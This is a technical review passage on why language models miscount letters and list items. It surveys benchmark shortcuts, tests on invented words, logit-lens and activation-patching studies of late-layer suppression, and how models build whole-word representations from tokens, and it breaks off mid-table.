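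Balancing the answers does not remove every shortcut. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, checked how well simple facts about a question predict its answer. In their first set of counting questions, always guessing the most common answer was right 31.1% of the time, but a predictor given only the word's length was right 43.9% of the time. Long words had higher counts because a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word.

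They then used equal numbers of questions for every combination of length and answer. Two other shortcuts remained. The letter in the question predicted the answer 46% of the time, because about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about e. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it 59% of the time, because the answer is always 1 for a word with no repeated letters.

The final version uses only words in which exactly two letters repeat earlier ones, such as "raspberry" (three r's) or "happiness" (two p's and two s's). It also asks only about letters that occur with every possible count among words of that length. Length, repetition and the letter in the question now predict the answer no better than always guessing the same count, at 22% to 27%. Predictions from a list of the letters in the word, without their counts, still reach 40.4%, so a model's score is evidence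 of counting only if it is higher than that.

### Held-out words and letters

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples, to count the r's in words. The training set had 7,790 words, and the test set had 7,790 different ones. GPT-4o learned to count r's in the test words, so it learned more than a list of answers.

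Training may have taught the model little more than how many r's each token contains. Held-out words share tokens with training words, so a model that has learned the number of r's in the token "berry" from one fruit's name can use it for another. The result is what we would expect from a model that had learned only these counts.

The study therefore also compared the original GPT-4o with the version trained on r, using the a's and m's in the same test words. It then trained further versions on a and on m, and tested each on all three letters.

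The second comparison, with a version trained on a's, is needed because a model that counts a's better after training on r's may have improved in several ways. It may have learned a procedure that works for any letter, learned to use counts of a's it already had, or learned only that the answer is a small number, usually 0 or 1. If the version trained on r's counts a's as well as the version trained on a's, the training taught little that was specific to one letter. If it does worse, part of what each version learned was facts about its own letter.

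Holding out whole tokens would be a stricter test than holding out words. Acharya and colleagues held out words in their work on hidden states, but they acknowledge that a test word's last token could also occur in the training words. This overlap can matter a lot. In Liu and colleagues' spelling experiment, training T5 on a word list hardly helped with common words, most of which are single tokens.

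A procedure that works for new symbols may still work better for some than for others. Dai and Fan asked models to count identical items in a row. One leading model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 such formats, however, models that counted far in one format generally did so in the others. The model explained 77% of the variation in how high they could count, and the format only 6%.

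### Small changes to "strawberry"

A model that has memorised the answer to a famous question should repeat that answer when the word changes slightly. Screenshots from 16 November 2025, in an appendix by Rabe and colleagues, fit this prediction. They write that the most advanced models could by then answer the plain strawberry question correctly, but that small variations still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis as a distraction. Other screenshots show errors on misspelled words and in counting the r's in an invented word.

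Rabe and colleagues describe these examples as "just a selection of a few attempts" to cause errors. The screenshots show that the errors occurred, but not how often.

A second set of screenshots, from 7 January 2026, is meant to show that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. That is plausible, but chat replies are weak evidence for it, because the question and its answer were widespread on the web by then and a model could have learned them from ordinary training text.

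The misspelled versions also can't distinguish a memorised answer from a corrected typing error. "Strawbery" has two r's, "strawberry" three and "strawberrry" four. A count table or an ordered spelling gives 2, 3 and 4, while an answer table gives 3 for all of them. But a model that treats the misspellings as typing errors also gives 3 each time, as would many people.

Language models tend to correct unlikely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each sentence contained an unlikely word in place of a similar, more likely one. Both models wrote the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in "their names were chanted for security reasons".

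Asking the model to write out the letters of "strawberrry" can help to show whether it corrected the spelling or recalled a stored answer. If it writes only three r's, it has corrected the word. If it writes four and still answers "three", it is more likely to have recalled a stored answer, although it may also have miscounted.

Larger changes make the typing-error explanation less plausible. Xu and Ma moved the first letter of "strawberry" to the end ("trawberrys"), moved the last to the front ("ystrawberr") and shuffled all the letters ("rasbretyrw"). Each version still has three r's. They also replaced the letters from left to right with a, b, c and so on, giving "abcdefghhi". The first r became c and the double r became hh, so no letter occurs three times. A change in accuracy on that string could come from the new answer as well as from the unfamiliar letters.

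### Invented words and 2026 models

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested such variants more systematically in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a study of how web page design influences AI agents that shop for people. To check that their models' reasoning setting had an effect, they asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times each with it set to high.

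The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100 without reasoning. The last row gives the share of all 500 replies in which the model wrote out the word's letters or went through them one by one.

| Question | Correct answer | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "raspberry" | 3 | 95 | 5 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
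| w's in "waspbewwy" | 3 | 0 | 9 | 100 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| w's in "raspberry" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| s's in "laspbelly" | 1 | 99 | 5 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| b's in "baspbebbby" | 5 | 90 | 44 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replies that go through the letters | | 5.2% | 0.4% | 96.0% | 67.8% | 87.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 was right 99 and 90 times about two of the invented words, which a memorised table of answers cannot explain. One of those words has the answer 5, which is an unlikely guess. The model was never right about the third invented word, "waspbewwy", but was right 95 times about "raspberry". "Waspbewwy" is "raspberry" with a w in place of every r, so the answer and the positions of the letters are the same. That difference alone would fit an answer table, but given the other two results, something more specific to "waspbewwy", perhaps its tokens, must have caused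 the failure.

GPT-5.4-mini did not reliably answer even the question about "raspberry". It did not always answer "1" either, since it was wrong 95 times about "laspbelly". Over all five questions it scored 32.6%, while a program that always prints "3" would score 40%.

The test includes only three invented words. Asking a model the same question a hundred times shows how consistently it answers, but adds no new words. A better test would generate hundreds of invented words with balanced answers.

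The two Claude models answered everything correctly with reasoning switched off, but they usually wrote out the letters in their visible replies. To write "w-a-s-p-b-e-w-w-y", a model needs the letters of the tokens in order, which neither an answer table nor a count table contains. These replies are therefore good evidence of stored spellings, but they don't show whether the models could count the letters without writing them out. A test of that has to restrict the reply to a number, as CharBench does.

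With reasoning set to high, accuracy across all models rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. The share of replies in which a model went through the letters, visibly or in its hidden reasoning, rose from 59.4% to 94.0%. Halimeh and colleagues found that models that already did this without reasoning gained the least. GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers on "waspbewwy", and GPT-5.4-mini from 9 to 81.

*SyntaxBench* covers far more strings but does not test how well models count a given letter. If models relied on stored answers about real words, they should do better on English words than on random strings. *SyntaxBench* reports a significant advantage for English in only two cases: DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) in finding the longest of several strings, and Gemma 4 in working out how many single-letter changes turn one string into another. However, random strings have shorter tokens, which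 could hide a small advantage from stored answers.

### Comparing several answers about one word

If a model uses one stored spelling of a word for every question, an error in that spelling should affect all its answers about that word in a predictable way. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and its one mistake was "b e c k e n d" for "backend". If GPT-4 worked from that spelling, it should also report that "backend" has two e's, no a, and e as its second letter. If it stored the answers separately, it could still get all of these questions right.

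A proper test would need many such errors. Suppose a model misspells 10% of words and miscounts a letter in 10%. If the errors are independent, both will occur in about 1% of words. If every miscount comes from a misspelling, both will occur in 10%. An overlap above 1% could also mean that some words are harder both to spell and to count letters in, so researchers should check whether the misspelling predicts the exact wrong count.

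Correct answers are much less informative, because separate stores also agree when they are all accurate. GPT-4 spells common tokens too well for this test, so testing it would require rare tokens or invented words. Each question also needs its own conversation, because once a model has written out a word, it can read the letters from the text when it answers the next question.

Count tables allow a different check, because the counts for all the letters in a word must add up to its length. "Seventeen" has four e's, two n's and one each of s, v and t, which makes nine letters. If a model gives three as the number of e's but gets the other counts and the length right, its counts add up to eight instead of nine, so its answers cannot all come from the same row of the table.

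A model may still have a word's spelling stored when its answers about that word disagree. When ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and then counted three e's, it may have had the right letters and miscounted them. GPT-4o scores much higher on CharBench for counting letters than for locating them, which could mean that it uses separate stores for the two tasks, or that it uses one set of spellings with a less reliable procedure for finding positions.

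### Common words

Fu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a word's frequency and counting errors, whereas one might expect a model with memorised answers to do better on common words. Xu and Ma found that models were no better at identifying letters in less common words.

These results are only weak evidence against memorised answers, because memorisation depends on how often people ask the question, not on how common the word is. A more informative test would compare "strawberry" with equally common words that have no famous question about them.

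McCoy and colleagues' tests show that the frequency of the input matters more when a model has to recall a fact than when it has to count. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted the items in a list, it made little difference whether the items were common or rare, and in two of the four comparisons the models did slightly better with rare ones. But when a model had to give a public figure's birthday, accuracy depended strongly on how often the person's name appears in web text. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have learned it in training.

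A model has to recall a token's letters, as it would a person's birthday, rather than work them out, as it would the length of a list. Poor results on rare tokens would therefore be consistent with all three strategies.

### Common answers

GPT-4 also tends to count more accurately when the correct answer is a common number. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 words or characters, with 30 lists of each length, and asked how many items each contained. GPT-4's accuracy was more closely related to how often the correct number appears in web text (a correlation of 0.84 for words and 0.88 for characters) than to the size of the number (0.70 and 0.76). In one example, it counted a list of 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

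To separate frequency from size, McCoy, Yao and colleagues compared especially common numbers with the two numbers on each side, such as 30 with 28, 29, 31 and 32. The average size was the same in both groups, but accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tested five models on lists of words. Accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, and in every model except Llama 3 it was more closely related to frequency than to size.

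The effect also occurs in a task that depends on individual letters. In the 2023 study, models had to join the first letters of seven words into a new word. All the words had seven letters and two tokens. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time when the result was a common word such as "stopped", and 67% of the time when it was a rare word such as "gamelin". GPT-4 wrote "gamelin" as "gamenil". For GPT-3.5 the figures were 39% and 18%.

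McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence in the question with how likely each answer was beforehand:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The second factor makes no difference if the evidence is perfect, but a language model's evidence rarely is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the answer to letter-counting questions is 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in 15%. The model is given a word with two r's, and its information about the letters favours 2 over 1 by three to one. The answer 1 gets a weight of 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 and 2 gets 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, so the model wrongly answers 1. If the information favours 2 by ten to one, the weight for 2 rises to 1.50 and the model answers correctly.

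The information about the letters could come from any of the three strategies, so a preference for common answers doesn't show which one a model uses. The preference can also make a model with partial knowledge of spelling look as if it had only learned to output "1".

Reasoning reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy at decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

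Counting reasoning tokens can reveal differences between tasks that don't show up in accuracy. o1 scored 100% at joining the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9% at joining the second letters, a rare one, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the model favours likely text as it writes its reasoning, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to likely answers.

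In Dai and Fan's tests of newer models, answers that were off by more than ten often fell on the same round numbers, whatever the true count. An error of a round size is not always a guess, however. In 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors on long lists, the answer was exactly 100 too low. The last digit was still right, so the model had dropped 100 from an otherwise correct count.

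## Where letter information sits inside models and why answers still go wrong

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined the hidden states of open models while the models spelled words and counted, to find out whether wrong answers come from missing information or from a failure to use it.

Besides probes, these studies use the logit lens and activation patching, which both depend on how a layer works. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier positions, using several parallel units called heads. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total of all the layers' contributions so far.

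### The logit lens

After the last layer, a model rescales the hidden state h and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If w_t is the row for token t, this gives the token a score called a logit, which the model converts into a probability:

L(t) = w_t · h

P(t) = exp L(t) / Σ exp L(u), summed over all tokens u

The logit lens applies this last step too early, to the hidden state from an earlier layer. For the prompt "The number of p's in apple is", it works like this:

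1. Run the model and save the hidden state at "is" after every layer.
2. Take the state after layer 20, for example, rescale it and multiply it by the output matrix.
3. Compare the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3".
4. Repeat this for the other layers.

If "2" ranks highest after layer 30 but "1" ranks highest at the end, one or more later layers changed the answer. The lens can also miss information, because training fits the output matrix to the last layer's states. An earlier layer may hold the count in a form that later layers still have to convert.

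### Activation patching

The logit lens only observes a model, while activation patching changes it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (April 2026) used pairs of prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" (answer 1) and "The number of a's in ada is" (answer 2). They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The procedure has four steps:

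1. Run the clean prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and measure how strongly the model prefers "1", the answer to the clean prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the preference for "1" again.

The preference, Δ, is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the average logit of the two likeliest other answers. The effect of the replacement is

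restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 for the clean prompt, −1 for the corrupted one and 0.5 after the replacement. The restored share is then 1.5 / 3, or 50%, so this hidden state carries a good part of what distinguishes the two prompts. A negative share means the clean state made the clean answer less likely. Researchers can narrow the search further by replacing the output of a single head or MLP.

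### Spelling out a token

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked where models get the letters when they spell. They tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters each. Each prompt gave three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a single token of at least five letters to spell. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, and Amber, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.9% perfectly. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

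Probes were then trained to identify each of the first five letters from the token's embedding alone. For Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the probes identified the first letter with more than 80% accuracy. Their accuracy dropped with each later letter, falling further behind that of the models' own spelling. For Amber, the probes did badly even on the first letter.

To find out where the other letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui probed the hidden states at the position just before each letter, such as the end of "token : t o" for the k of "token". Probes on early layers identified the letter fairly often, but in most of the models accuracy dropped in the middle layers. It then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, about 45% of the way through Llama 3, and became almost perfect near the end. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was also highest at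 the breakthrough layer, which suggests that the model retrieves the letters from that token's position around that layer.

The almost perfect scores in the last layers are expected because the model is about to write the letter, so its hidden state has to contain it. The weak result from the embeddings is more interesting. An embedding identifies its token, so in principle it always determines the whole spelling. But a probe can only find letters in a held-out token if the embeddings of different tokens represent those letters in a similar way. If they don't, the layers must store the letters more or less token by token. A result from Hiraoka and Inui fits this idea. When they switched off the 100 most influential units in Llama 3's MLPs for a given letter position, accuracy fell only slightly for the first two positions but more for later ones. The units involved in later letters also varied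 more from token to token.

Acharya and colleagues found more letter information in the embeddings than Hiraoka and Inui did. They probed 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a sentence that mentions a word but contains no question about it. After discounting simple clues such as word length, about 70% of what the probes could read about a word's last letter was already present before the first layer. Different tests may explain part of the gap, because Acharya and colleagues' held-out words could share tokens with the training words, while Hiraoka and Inui tested only on new tokens.

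When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, probes could read that letter more easily at the end of the prompt. This gain grew with model size, but only in later layers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the last letter was still less readable there than at the word itself, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it was more readable. Probes could also read word length at the end of the prompt once the question asked for it, but from the word's own tokens they did no better than a predictor that knew only which letters the word contains. Models therefore seem to retrieve some properties of a word and work out others when they need them.

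### Readable counts and wrong answers

Spelling a word out gives a model a separate step for each letter, but a direct answer to "How many p's are in apple?" has to come from a single pass through the layers. Datta and colleagues studied direct answers in twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, half base models and half trained to follow instructions. The correct answers to their 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%.

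The base models scored close to that. Gemma and Qwen nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the possible counts. Most of the instruction-trained models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

Datta and colleagues also report that the models did worse on vowels and on words with more tokens. But a model that always answers "1" is right only when the letter appears once. Vowels repeat more often than consonants, and words with more tokens tend to be longer, so the correct answer is probably 2 or 3 more often in both groups. We can therefore learn little from these patterns about how the models count.

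Linear probes read letter counts from the hidden states much more accurately than the models stated them in their answers. For each letter, the researchers trained the probes on about 1,000 words per count and tested them on other words. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of all the models. In Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, probes for single tokens exceeded 90% in the early layers, but those at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, stayed below 80%. The probes could also read the correct count when the model answered wrongly.

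Activation patching showed that, from the middle layers onwards, information moved from the word and the letter towards the end of the prompt. But the researchers found no attention head dedicated to moving it. The restoring effects were mostly below 5% and scattered over many layers, and the heads with the strongest effects had no attention pattern the researchers could interpret.

They then used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer takes over. They measured the average gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct one, using about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. The last layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen and 7 in Llama. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much each part of the model lowered the correct answer's probability.

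| Part of the model | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4% | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| MLP in the last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the correct count and that a few late components then suppress it.

### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Long words are more common among the higher counts, so a probe can score well partly by detecting word length. Acharya and colleagues found this shortcut in their first set of counting questions. On that set, their probes beat predictors that used only simple facts about the word in just 2 of 16 models. After the researchers removed the shortcuts, the probes beat these predictors in 14 of 16, by up to 26 percentage points. Models therefore seem to hold some information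 about counts, but raw probe scores probably exaggerate it. About half of this information remained at the end of the prompt when the prompt included the letter but no request for a count, so models don't produce all of it in order to answer.

The probes' task was also easier than the model's. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so each could rely on a different pattern in the hidden state. The model has a single output row for the token "2", which has to work for every letter. Training one probe on 25 letters and testing it on the remaining letter would show whether the model represents "two" the same way across letters.

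The measure of suppression is also flawed, because the gap in probability between a wrong answer and the correct one can grow even when the correct answer isn't suppressed. Suppose that before the last layer the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and the correct answer, "2", a probability of 1%, with the rest spread over other tokens. After the last layer, the probabilities are 60% and 30%. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 30, but the correct answer is thirty times as likely as before, and "1" is still twice as likely as "2". The last layer has only shifted probability from other tokens to these two numbers.

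Looking only at wrong answers makes it even easier to find suppression. A model that has no count at all and picks 1, 2 or 3 at random in its last layer would be wrong two thirds of the time, and in all of those cases the last layer would favour another answer over the correct one. In the remaining third, it would favour the correct answer. A researcher who examined only the wrong answers would find suppression every time, although the layer has no consistent effect for or against the correct answer. Llama's nearly even answers come close to this case.

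Qwen's late push towards "1" is probably real, since the model gives that answer so often. But it harms only the prompts whose answer is 2 or 3, and helps those whose answer is 1. McCoy and colleagues' account of common answers would also predict this preference, which is sensible outside a balanced test.

Datta and colleagues cite one patching result as further support. Replacing the output of one attention head in Qwen with its clean version lowered the preference for the correct answer by 10 to 15%. However, they averaged such scores by giving more weight to those larger in magnitude, which can suggest an effect even when the ordinary average is zero. For example, three scores of +0.1 and one of −0.3 have an ordinary average of zero but a weighted average of −0.1. They also describe the head as being in the final layer, which they label layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.

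The researchers also argue that the failure is structural, because models of 7 to 9 billion parameters behaved like the smaller ones. A newer model makes this doubtful. The largest Qwen3.5 model in SyntaxBench counted letters accurately without written reasoning, so models of this general kind can use the letter counts in their hidden states when they answer.

### Interventions that could settle it

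The missing experiment would change the count inside the model and test whether the answer changes. Researchers could take two words of equal length, one containing one r and the other three, and swap only the part of the hidden state from which the probe reads the count. If the model uses this count, its answer for the first word should move from 1 towards 3. Swapping a random part of the same size should have little effect.

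The exchange may not affect the answers of a model that performs at chance, though, and that result alone would not show why. Researchers should therefore repeat the exchange with the late components switched off. If the answer then follows the exchanged count, the count had a path to the output that late layers were blocking, as Datta and colleagues believe. If the answer still doesn't change, the model could contain a readable count that it never uses. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for the answers 1, 2 and 3, because removing a preference for "1" will raise accuracy for some answers and lower it for others.

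Researchers already do similar experiments on other kinds of counting. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) swaps hidden states between prompts with different counts and measures how often the model's new answer matches the count in the prompt that the state came from. It uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, which ensures the model has a working route from the count to the answer.

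Information that a probe can read from a model's hidden states may or may not affect the model's answer. Dai and Fan shifted the count signal at every item of a list in six open models. In three of them the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the signal, and in the other three it did not respond. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) swapped hidden states between prompts that asked for sentences of different lengths. At one position, the length information affected the output only up to layer 18, so any that a probe found there in later layers would no longer affect the output.

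*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), by contrast, describes a model that clearly uses a character count. When the researchers removed the part of its hidden state that tracks how many characters the current line contains, its predictions changed substantially only where the next token was a line break, which is where such a count is useful.

### Counting visible items

Errors in counting whole words cannot come from letters hidden inside tokens. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small instruction-trained models how often "apple", a single token, occurs in a list. In one version, "banana" replaced one of the ten apples.

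| Model | Ten apples, with spaces | Ten apples, with commas | Nine apples and a banana, with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Models can therefore miscount even when tokenisation is not the cause. But the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters counted ten apples correctly, while in Datta and colleagues' test it mostly answered "1" for letters that occur up to three times. The prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a model that can count ten objects must have some further difficulty with letters.

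As in the letter-counting study, probes could read the correct number almost perfectly while the model answered wrongly. In each of the three models that miscounted the apples, Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to MLPs late in the network. The main MLP in each model was 86% to 93% of the way through.

Here too, the probes have a shortcut. When every item is one token and the rest of the prompt stays the same, the number of items determines the prompt's length, so a probe could infer the count from the position of the last token. A high score therefore does not show that the model has counted anything.

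The interventions gave different results in the two Llama models. In the smaller one, the lens showed "12" before the suspected MLP and "8" after it for every list of 8 to 15 apples, so for a list of ten the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. Switching off the MLP never produced the right answer, and for a list of eight apples, doing so changed a correct 8 to a 7. The MLP affects the answer, but there is no sign that it was overwriting a correct one.

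The evidence for overwriting is stronger in the larger Llama model. For ten apples, the lens showed "10" just before a late MLP and "14" after it. Venkatesh replaced this MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words. The model then counted 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly and was only one too high for 10 and 12. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restored the correct count of ten. Each condition was tested with a single prompt, but the letter-counting study lacks this kind of evidence.

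Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposed a different obstacle. The prompts asked, for instance, how many cats a passage mentions when it also mentions dogs. Probes again read the count almost perfectly, and the varying number of other animals makes passage length a poorer clue. The pattern that encodes the count, however, was almost at right angles to the output rows for the digits. If c is the direction in which the hidden state moves as the count grows, then moving it by an amount a changes the logit of "3" to

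w₃ · (h + ac) = w₃ · h + a(w₃ · c)

When c and w₃ are at right angles, w₃ · c is zero, and the count has no direct effect on the logit.

To test this, Garcia retrained only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows accuracy when the model's answers were restricted to these digits.

| Task | Original model | Nine rows retrained | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
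| Count animals in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Count a letter | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Add two numbers | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Count items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Nine output rows that choose among nine digits are themselves a linear probe. The large gains, especially for letters, therefore confirm that the count is readable but don't show that the original model used it. When the retrained model could write freely, it got none of the animal questions right.

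Adjusting the attention layers worked better in free writing than adjusting the output rows. Adding a small set of parameters to those layers and training them on a mixture of three tasks raised average accuracy to 83.1%. Letter counting improved less, reaching only 51.2% in a separate run. The scores alone don't show whether such training repairs an existing route to the answer or teaches the model a new one.

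Right angles do not explain why a model fails either, because the same Qwen3 model counted correctly 88.7% of the time on varied everyday prompts while the count was still almost at right angles to the digit rows. Later layers can evidently convert a count into a digit even when the output matrix cannot read it directly. When the original model could write freely, its accuracy on animals ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt format and the length of answer allowed, so the way the question is asked accounts for some of the failures.

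### Several causes

All three studies of visible items agree with Datta and colleagues that a count can be readable inside a model that answers wrongly, but they differ on what happens next. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026) compared models on the same prompts and found that their mistakes don't share a single pattern. Ait Hou and colleagues asked seven instruction-trained models to count the items in 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long.

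Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters counted every list of ten common words correctly, but only 5% of lists of eleven. When it was wrong, it usually gave a nearby even number instead of the correct odd one. The table shows four of the models. The second column gives the difference in accuracy between lists of 10, 12 or 14 items and lists of 11, 13 or 15. The last column shows how often a probe could read the true count when the model's answer was wrong.

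| Model | Advantage of even lengths | Typical wrong answer | True count readable after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +40 points | a nearby even number | 85% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | +24 points | a nearby even number | 90% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | +5 points (not significant) | one of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −24 points | a number that is too low | 96% |

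If all these errors came from the same limit on the input, such as attention spread over too many items, we would expect the models to fail in similar ways. Splitting the items into more tokens did not make them harder to count either.

The same intervention can have different effects on models that make the same kind of mistake. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the output of a late MLP and halved its strength. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A late component can therefore influence the answer without being a fault that researchers can simply remove.

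The study also shows that how easily a probe can read something is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. Llama writes a number such as 11 as a single token, so the hidden state at the last layer fully determines its answer. Yet a probe trained to read the number that Llama was about to give succeeded on only 76% of Llama's errors, while the probe for the true count, which Llama did not give, succeeded on 96%.

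Training after the main stage seems to shape the errors. The base versions of Qwen already did better on words of even length, and for common words, instruction training widened the gap from 47 to 77 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. OLMo developed its preference for certain mid-sized numbers mainly during later training. The researchers found nothing in the training data that explains either preference.

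They attribute the errors to differences in how the models produce answers, not to an inability to count. The effect of changing the prompt supports this. When told to list the items before giving a number, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo all reached 97% to 100% accuracy for both odd and even lengths.

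## How models build representations of whole words from pieces

Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as four tokens: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of them means anything like "north" or "east", so the model has to combine them before it can use what it has learned about the word. Researchers call this step detokenisation. It usually produces a hidden state for the whole word at the word's last token, the first position that can attend to all the pieces.

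### Reading the word at its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether hidden states distinguish real words from scrambled ones. They took 10,000 words that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 receives as two to four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled tokens between words but kept typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A probe of the hidden state at the last token told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13 of 32, compared with 50% for guessing.

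The probe might have detected familiar sequences of tokens instead of whole words. But its accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, which suggests that the complete word matters. This control is imperfect because the last token comes one piece later, so it also provides more evidence of whether the sequence is familiar.

In further tests, the researchers identified the particular word from the hidden state. They took words that normally form one token, split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the token whose embedding best matched the hidden state at the last piece. This is the logit lens with the embedding table in place of the output matrix. They also added typing errors, which change how a word is split, so "develpoment" becomes "de", "vel", "p" and "oment".

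Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice", where the word would go. The test succeeded if the model wrote out the whole word.

| Word | Test | Correct at the best layers | Correct at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split artificially | closest embedding | over 80% | 93.2% |
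| Single-token word with a typing error | closest embedding | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that always takes several tokens | model repeats it | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row is the most impressive because the model never received such hidden states as input during training. It shows directly that a single hidden state can contain enough information to reproduce a word of several tokens. Kaplan and colleagues infer that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than its vocabulary, and that the 22.6% of words it never repeated may be missing from it. But the model may have represented some of those words in a form that did not work with this prompt.

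### How attention and MLPs combine the pieces

The same study describes two steps. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a two-token word draws on the piece before it more than a single-token word draws on the word before it. Over the next 15 layers, it draws on that piece less, while the MLPs add information about the whole word.

The researchers tested the second step by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and switching off the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while switching off random MLPs made little difference. The test partly guarantees this result, because they removed the outputs that pointed to the word and then checked whether the hidden state still pointed to it.

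A second test is more convincing because it measures the model's answers. Llama 2 named the capitals of 95% of countries when each country's name was one token and 88% when it was split in two. Switching off random MLPs lowered the 88% to 74%, and switching off the MLPs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore needs the outputs of the matching MLPs to use what it has learned about the country.

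Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly with activation patching. They split single-token words in two and measured how similar the hidden state at the second piece was, near the end of Llama 2, to the one for the intact word. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. Some splits worked much better than others:

| Split | Similarity to the intact word |
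|---|---|
| po · or | 0.91 |
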